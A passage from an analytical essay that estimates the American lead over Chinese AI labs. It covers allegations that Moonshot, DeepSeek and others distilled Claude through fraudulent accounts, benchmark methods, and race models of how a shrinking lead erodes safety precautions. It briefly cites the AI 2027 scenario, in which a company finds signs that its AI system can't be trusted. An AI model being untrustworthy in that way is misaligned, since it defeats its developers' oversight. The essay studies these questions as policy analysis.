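If cheap copying was the main reason R1 came so close, Chinese developers should have fallen back as reasoning training became expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in mid-July 2026, counts against that prediction. According to The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only the American flagships, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The prediction could still hold if Moonshot had more chips, or more help from American models, than it admitted. The White House alleged both, saying that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips, had used others in Thailand, and had trained K3 on the outputs of American models.

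### The distillation accusations

OpenAI made the first accusation soon after R1's release, saying it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. Liu reports that in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American work. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million, as Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*.

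The White House made the accusation about K3 in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had secretly distilled American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's Fable 5 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic published a longer report in September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

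Anthropic's two reports give these counts of exchanges with Claude:

| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
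| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

The table can't be used to rank the companies because the periods it covers differ too much. In September Anthropic also claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot declined to comment on that report, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

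The Chinese side denies the general charge. DeepSeek's researchers said in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying other models' reasoning, but acknowledged that the web text used to train V3 probably included some written by AI. China's Ministry of Commerce said the American claims "lack factual basis" and pointed out that Chinese models had appeared very soon after American ones. The ministry also called distillation widespread in both countries, according to CSET's introduction to a translation of the ministry's July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

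Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made the argument about timing more pointedly. Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, he wrote, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Fable explains most of K3's ability, but it does not rule out distillation. Kundu reports that Anthropic had withdrawn public access to Fable in June, so the model had been available before then. A developer can also add distilled examples near the end of training, and Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Above all, Moonshot could have used older models. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, and the attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. The White House's claim about Fable therefore has less public support than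 the broader claim that Moonshot trained on Claude.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that industry partners sometimes saw the same activity. But the records are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found in a public test that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained a lot of Claude's writing, but it doesn't show how the writing got there, since anyone who trains on recent web pages will collect some. The experts Shen quotes also objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which affects whether the alleged copying counts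 as theft but not whether it happened.

Almost none of this evidence concerns R1. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it, and R1-Zero learned to reason without examples from a teacher model. Distillation may have improved V3, but it is a poor explanation for the jump from V3 to R1. The case for heavy distillation is much stronger for the Chinese models of 2026, though the number of exchanges does not show how much a model gained from them. Anthropic says it found large gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

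Anthropic also argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It said that people mistake copied abilities for homegrown innovation and wrongly conclude that the controls don't work, and that collecting and training on millions of answers itself requires advanced chips. The second point is weaker. If a follower can use a modest number of chips to get abilities that the leader needed a great many to develop, chip controls protect less of the lead, as Anthropic concedes when it says distillation undermines them. The more direct remedy is to make the answers harder to collect.

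### Why a distiller may stay close without overtaking

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. The student model improves wherever the teacher is better, but it has no good answer to copy on problems the teacher can't solve, so imitation alone brings it only to roughly the teacher's level. The developer also has to wait for the leader to release a model, and then needs time to collect answers and train on them. If MiniMax's 24-hour switch is typical, the collecting can start almost immediately after the release.

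Distillation would keep a follower a short and fairly steady distance behind the leader's products, and that distance would grow if the leader stopped releasing its best models. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Safeguards on a released model can also make copying harder. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

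K3's uneven abilities partly fit this pattern. British and American government institutes found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A model that had learned mainly from guarded American models might well be weak in that area, but so might one whose developers had other priorities.

The limit is not absolute, because few developers only imitate. A student model can start from the teacher's level and then improve through reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did without a teacher. A developer can also combine the strengths of several teachers, or use one to grade another's answers, as Anthropic says Zhipu did. K3 may be an example of a student passing its teacher, if Moonshot learned mostly from Opus. It scored higher than Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, though it remained behind Anthropic's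 best public model. But going beyond the teacher takes the developer's own ideas and computing power, so chip shortages matter again. The best evidence of independence would be a Chinese model that solves many problems no available American model can solve. The Ministry of Commerce claims that some Chinese models already lead in certain capabilities, but a small lead on a benchmark would not prove independence.

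### Released models and unreleased ones

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. The internal lead also depends on how long each side keeps a finished model to itself. For a pair of equally good models:

internal lead = public lead + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release

Amodei's dates give a rough example. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, six months before DeepSeek released V3. Amodei wrote in late January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, which implies a delay of about two to five months between training and release. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, so its delay was at most about a month. If V3's delay was one month, the gap in training dates was seven to ten months, the range Amodei gave. That range may understate the American lead, because it treats the two models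 as equals and Amodei thought Sonnet was still notably better.

Release dates understated the American lead in this case because Anthropic held its model back for longer. They would understate it more for a system like Mythos, which the public cannot use at all. If Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some requests to Claude, as they were accused of doing in 2026, anyone who tested their models through the companies' own services may have been grading Claude without knowing it. The Chinese models would then have looked closer to the American ones than they were. Testers can avoid this by running the published weights on their own machines.

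Release dates can also overstate the lead. An American company under pressure may release a model as soon as it is ready, while a Chinese one may hold back a finished model for political reasons or because it lacks the chips to serve customers. A chip shortage is a plausible reason for Moonshot, which stopped accepting new users a few days after K3's launch because it had run short of computing power. Such a developer could have a better model than the one it sells, and its American rivals could not learn this from public test scores.

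## Measuring the lead from R1 to late 2026

Outsiders can only compare released models, and even for those, estimates of the American lead differ widely. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, and Stanford University's AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, 2026). Weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's newest model and put it about eight months behind. Both estimates can be right, because a small difference in score can represent many months of progress.

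### Counting the months

A lag in months can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest one. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leader's newest model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually mean the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking one is a forecast. A developer wondering how long it can safely wait needs the forecast.

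Two models rarely have exactly the same ability, so an analyst has to choose which American model to compare with the follower's. Using the nearest weaker one overstates the lag, and using the nearest stronger one understates it. scaling01 reports both numbers as a range and also fits a trend line to each country's best models, which is less sensitive to the timing of one release but can hide a real change of pace.

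The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. The lag grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model. Many estimates appear just after a strong Chinese release, when the lag is shortest.

If progress speeds up, a follower that stays six months behind the leader falls further behind in what its models can do. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. At that pace, a leader six months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the follower can. If the doubling took eight months, the leader's tasks would be only 1.7 times as long.

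### Why a percentage gap can shrink while the lag stays the same

Leaderboards usually show a lead as a difference in score. This is easy to read, but scores can't exceed 100%, so on a nearly saturated test, where the best models get almost every question right, the leader can't score much higher than its closest rivals.

Suppose a leader's odds of answering a question correctly triple every eight months, and a follower reaches each of the leader's scores eight months later.

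| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0 | 8 months |
| 8 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0 | 8 months |
| 16 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 15.0 | 8 months |
| 24 | 96.4% | 90.0% | 6.4 | 8 months |
| 32 | 98.8% | 96.4% | 2.4 | 8 months |

The gap falls from 25 points to 2.4, although the follower is just as far behind in time. On a very hard test, both models start near zero and the gap widens as they improve, again with no change in the lag.

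CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, show a similar pattern. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 97%, 96% and 96%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, 99% and 96%. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The apparent size of OpenAI's lead therefore depends on the test, from almost nothing in mathematics to a wide gap in hacking.

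Percentages are even less informative on an Elo scale, which rates models by how often they beat each other. On one such scale, a test of professional work run by Artificial Analysis (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 1668 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 1760. K3's score is about 5% lower, but the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model would cut the gap to about 3% without changing any result. The 92-point difference is more useful. Under the usual Elo formula, it means Fable should win about 63% of their comparisons.

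### Combined indexes, government tests and developers' claims

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. As scaling01 explains, it gives each benchmark a difficulty, the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. The index then finds the model abilities that best fit all the scores. It has no maximum, so the gaps between models can keep growing as long as some of the benchmarks remain hard.

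CAISI uses a simpler version without the slope. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

Both methods reduce ability to a single number, which is a poor summary of models with very uneven skills. New models also have few results at first, so their early scores are uncertain. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is quicker to produce, but its test weights are set by hand. scaling01 calculates that 58% of the weight goes to agentic tasks (where a model takes many steps on its own) and short coding problems, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness more than general ability.

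Government testers can use private questions, which developers have had less chance to train on, but outsiders cannot inspect those questions. The testers may also have interests of their own. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes the centre as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

Developers choose which of their models' test results to publish and how to run the tests. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking lists R1 at 25.4% on the same test. DeepSeek did not necessarily exaggerate, because CAISI says its SWE-bench scores are usually lower than other evaluators', probably because of different instructions, software tools and limits on how much a model may write. Still, comparing one tester's score for a Chinese model with another's score for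 an American one is unreliable.

### The estimates that followed R1

In March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese start-up 01.AI and once headed Google China, told Reuters he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind "in everything". After R1, he thought the gap was probably three months in some core technologies and that China was ahead in a few areas. Free Malaysia Today's headline, *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*, omits the qualification about core technologies. Lee was giving an expert's impression and didn't describe any measurement behind it.

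*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the American security company Recorded Future, estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones in May and that the gap was narrowing. It relied on public Elo scores, other benchmarks and expert opinion.

Tests of cyber skills showed a longer lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months. It doesn't name those models, but R1 came out at the start of that period and was weak at cyber tasks. CAISI's table shows that R1 solved 16.7% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released four months later, solved 46.9%.

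Lee's three-month estimate fits R1's lag behind OpenAI's reasoning models, which was one to a little over four months. It understates the lead in AI as a whole, because DeepSeek had come closest in the skills that made R1 famous.

Epoch AI has the longest data series on the gap. Since 2023, every model at the top of its index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. This average covers good and bad periods for China, so it is a better baseline than an estimate made in the week of a famous release.

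### Kimi K2 and a slow end to 2025

Moonshot designed Kimi K2, its July 2025 model, for tasks that take many steps and use software tools. In November it added K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before answering. CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 from August. K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 56.2%, ten points below Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older.

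Epoch's scores suggest that the lag grew during these months. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 144.9 in April. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July, about three months later; K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November, almost seven months later; and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, seven and a half months later. Three months is below Epoch's stated minimum of four, so Epoch presumably matches models by a slightly different rule. Meanwhile, the best American score rose from 146.8 for o3 in April to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November.

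Each score has a margin of error of at least two or three points, which is too wide to rank the three Chinese models against each other. The American gain is too large to be explained by that margin. Six months after R1, a Chinese model was close behind on Epoch's index too, but China then made little measurable progress for the rest of the year while American developers kept improving their models.

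K2 did matter because it brought a second Chinese company to DeepSeek's level, so China's position no longer depended on one laboratory's release schedule. CAISI described this as growing depth in the Chinese industry.

### DeepSeek V4: three to six months, or eight

DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's own technical report as saying that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". The technical report compares V4's reasoning and agentic skills with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all about five months old at the time.

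CAISI found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. It read DeepSeek's published scores as a claim to match Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Comparing eight months with two overstates the disagreement, because DeepSeek's own description of its model is less flattering than its scores. The company's upper estimate of the lag is six months, two less than CAISI's.

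Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 looks level with the American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, but does worse on several that the report leaves out, including ARC-AGI-2, the hacking challenges and PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science test GPQA Diamond, so it is unlikely to have run the model incorrectly.

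CAISI's weighting also works against V4. It weights five fields equally, but V4 has only one test result in each of two fields, cyber and abstract reasoning. Those two results, among V4's worst, count for two-fifths of the total, while the three mathematics contests on which it nearly matched GPT-5.5 share one-fifth. Other equally defensible weights would probably give a somewhat shorter lag.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between the United States and China widening, with Artificial Analysis's index, where the gap is fairly steady. CAISI's text is more cautious than its chart and says only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months.

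UK AISI's results are a useful check because it belongs to a different government and used its own cyber tests. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated attack against a corporate network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4 Pro and was not the best American model at such work. DeepSeek's estimate seems about right for short tasks and CAISI's for long ones. That puts V4's overall lag at roughly five to eight months, close to Epoch's average and longer than the gap between R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models.

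### Kimi K3: a few weeks, or half a year

Few people expected the next Chinese release to narrow the gap much. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lag. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. SemiAnalysis had written a week earlier that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

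Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided among 896 specialised sub-networks, of which only 16 handle each request. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work and none tested cyber skills or very long documents.

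The first independent results were also strong. Axios reports that K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in web-page design tests by the evaluator Arena. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 first on a test of automating office software and second, behind Fable 5, on a private test of long office projects. On Artificial Analysis's test of professional work, K3 scored 1668 points, compared with 1600 for Opus 4.8 and 1190 for K3's predecessor, K2.6.

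Estimates of K3's lag range from a few weeks to about six months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the lag at a couple of weeks in its headline. It cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that K3 had overturned the accepted estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Fable 5, then 37 days old. scaling01 converts this to a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

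That range leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April for a limited group of users. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5. If it would also have scored above K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, the United States had passed K3's level at least 3.3 months before K3 appeared. How close K3 appears therefore depends largely on whether an analyst counts an American model that few people could use.

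The ECI gives a longer lag. From the first available results, scaling01 calculated an unofficial score of 155.5 for K3, which falls between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro and implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines through each country's best models put the lag at 6.1 months. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The score is a rough estimate, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. That range is equivalent to more than three months of progress at the pace scaling01 gives for OpenAI, about 14 points a year.

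People who tried K3 mostly gave similar estimates of its lag. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He also noted that its unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. According to The Decoder, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026 in agentic coding, which would be a lag of three and a half to six and a half months. Ball works for a competitor, but he called K3 a very good model and had no obvious reason to choose a figure so close to the other estimates.

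K3 was weakest in cyber. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's code into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the best American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network attack, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5.

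The institutes did not estimate a lag in months from these results. They found K3 clearly better than Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in cyber a month earlier and had reached only step 11. UK AISI had put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the network attack. K3 was therefore a real advance in cyber too, but on these tests it was still much more than a few weeks behind.

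### V4.1 Flash and the forecasts of November 2026

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a general leaderboard, where Anthropic's best model had 83.4. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence described this as a 3% gap. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that the gap had been 15% earlier in the year and about 9% in May, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports 6% in June.

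DeepSeek was close to the American model in the latest LiveBench comparison. The American model's odds of a correct answer were only about 1.2 times DeepSeek's, which would be a lag of about one month at the pace in the invented example, where odds triple every eight months. Saturation does not explain the small gap, because scores in the low 80s still leave room for improvement.

But LiveBench tests models on questions, puzzles and set tasks, whereas the other Chinese models of 2026 trailed most on long, independent work. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg report, cautioned that such rankings shift. The Straits Times adds that V4.1 Flash ranked sixth and that three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A single strong result is easier to get by chance, or by training for the test, than several good results across different kinds of work.

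By late November, Ahmed (2026) had warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is a projection, so it should not count as a measurement of a wider gap.

### Whether the lead shrank

The table below lists the estimates in order of the models they describe. Percentages and months are not interchangeable, and the projection in the last row is not comparable with the measurements above it.

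| Model or period | Date of estimate | Source | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | models up to December 2025 | Epoch AI | combined index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| After R1 | March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, in Free Malaysia Today | expert's impression | 3 months in some core technologies, down from 6 to 9 |
| After R1 | May 2025 | Recorded Future | public Elo scores, benchmarks and expert opinion | 3 to 6 months |
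| Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | 2025, published in 2026 | UK AISI | government cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | calculated from Epoch's scores | match with o4-mini | almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | DeepSeek, in Council on Foreign Relations | developer's claim | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CAISI | public and private tests in five fields | about 8 months |
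| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | UK AISI | government cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01 | unofficial ECI score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Mowshowitz | reviewer's judgement | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | LiveBench score | 3% |
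| Chinese models in general | November 2026 | Ahmed | projection | up to 9 months |

The lead was short in reasoning when R1 appeared, grew in the second half of 2025, and was probably five to eight months when V4 came out. K3 then reduced it to perhaps four to six months. Most of the broader estimates fall between four and eight months, and the very short ones rely on a single index or leaderboard, or cover only a few skills.

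There is some evidence of a lasting reduction in the lead. UK AISI's two cyber estimates are especially useful because the same institute made both, and they fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Bloomberg's percentages also fell steadily through 2026. But UK AISI's figures cover only one field, and it warned that they do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lead was probably a month or two shorter in the summer of 2026 than at the end of 2025, but it is much less clear that it was shorter than in January 2025.

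R1 was therefore strong evidence against a lead of a year or more, and nothing since has supported a lead that long. Anyone who concluded that the lead had fallen to three months or less mistook its low point in one kind of skill for the overall lead. Of the three leads in the earlier invented example, the later evidence best fits the middle one, about six months.

The forward-looking gap may be longer than the backward-looking one. scaling01 gives Mythos Preview an ECI of about 161 and expects Moonshot or Zhipu to reach that level in late December 2026, nearly nine months after Mythos Preview was announced. The trend for China as a whole points to March 2027, a gap of 11 months. A Chinese model that scored 161 well before December would be good evidence that the lead had really shrunk. If none had reached 161 by mid-2027, K3 would look like another temporary low point in the gap.

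## How the size of a lead affects the incentive to cut safety

A shorter American lead worries people partly because they see a lead as time for safety work. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to six months testing a system and still release it first. If people had assumed a twelve-month lead and R1 revealed that it was only six, developers had half as much time for testing as people had thought.

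Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, that the United States should keep a healthy lead partly so that it could give some of it up if its systems needed more safety work. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, the leading American company must decide whether to give up some of its lead when it finds signs that its best system can't be trusted. A Chinese rival is only months behind. The company slows down in one ending and races on in the other.

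A leader might not wait as long as its lead allows. It might instead use the lead to sell more products or get further ahead. Its rivals also choose how careful to be, and their choices depend on what they expect the leader to do. Game theorists have built several models of such races. In the models that include hostility between rivals, hostility makes a race more dangerous, but whether a small lead is more dangerous than a large one depends on the model.

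### Why a close rival makes the leader less safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. They describe each team with a few numbers:

- Capability, *c*, is how good the team is at building AI. It lies between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- The safety level, *s*, is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
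- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The payoff is 1 if the team itself builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability *c* minus its safety level *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams never finish, so their safety levels have no effect.

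Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. It would then win, with a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it holds back instead, the leader wins and the second team's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Holding back is at least as good when

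*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader has no reason to go below this level, because it is winning and fewer precautions would only make a disaster more likely. If it chose a higher level, the second team would cut its own precautions and overtake it. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

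With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The second team could win by choosing a level just under 0.05, for a payoff of about 0.05. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.25 × 0.2, also 0.05, so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. If the leader had chosen a safer level of 0.5, the second team could have won with a level just under 0.3, and it would much prefer that payoff of about 0.3 to the 0.1 it would get by letting the leader win.

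| Lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.8 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

This supports the intuition that a larger lead makes the leader more careful, but only until the lead is as large as the enmity. At that point the leader is already taking every precaution, so a larger lead adds no safety.

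Leads in this model are in units of capability, and one unit is worth as much in the race as abandoning every precaution. If a developer could release a system ten months earlier by dropping all its safety work, a six-month lead would be 0.6 units. The ten months are invented, and the real figure may be much smaller. With an enmity of 0.8, the leader would be completely safe only with a lead of at least eight months. Learning that its lead is nine months instead of twelve would therefore not change its safety level, but learning that it is three months instead of six would halve that level, from 0.75 to 0.375. Both surprises shorten the lead by three months, so judging how much R1 mattered for safety requires knowing where the lead started as well as how far it fell.

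A rival's release can also bring more competitors into the race, as R1 did when DeepSeek published its weights. Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams know each other's capabilities, each additional team raises the risk of disaster, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formula gives a 42% chance of disaster for two teams and 67% for five.

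### Why more information can raise the average danger

R1 also gave American and Chinese developers better information about each other. One might expect this to help, since a leader that overestimates its rival will hurry for no reason. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by comparing three situations. In one, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, they know everyone's. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

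| Enmity | Range of capabilities | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its own or its rival's capability has, as far as it can tell, an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety level slightly, it gains a small extra chance of winning but bears the extra risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. When capabilities vary widely, a small cut rarely changes who wins, so it isn't worth making.

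A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it expects to lose otherwise. A strong team can be careful and still expect to win. A disaster is therefore likely only if both teams are weak, because otherwise a strong team wins. When everyone knows everything, even a very strong leader cuts its precautions if its rival is nearly as strong. Two teams are close together more often than they are both very weak, so full information is usually the most dangerous of the three situations when enmity is high. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, shown in the last row of the table. If enmity is low and capabilities vary little, teams are safer knowing everything than knowing only their own capability.

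Conservation of expected evidence means that, before a release, nobody can expect the news to shorten their estimate of the lead on average. But they can still expect it to raise the danger on average, because developers will act on what they learn, and a leader may cut more safety after bad news than it adds after good news.

### Learning that a rival is close, or that it is far away

In the Armstrong model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. Their model has two states, each with a performance *k* equal to its capability minus its safety level. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

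exp(*m kᵢ*) / [exp(*m kᵢ*) + exp(*m kⱼ*)]

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 0, the winner is random. As *m* grows, a small advantage raises the chance of winning by more, and at the extreme the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model. A state with a performance advantage of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5, and 88% if it is 10.

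Decisiveness has the largest effect when two states are exactly level. A small cut in safety then raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the cut. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, where *s* is the safety level both have chosen. The cost is the added risk of disaster, which the state bears in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the cost balance when *s* × *e* × *m*/4 = 1/2, so

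*s* = 2/(*em*), or 1 if this is more than 1

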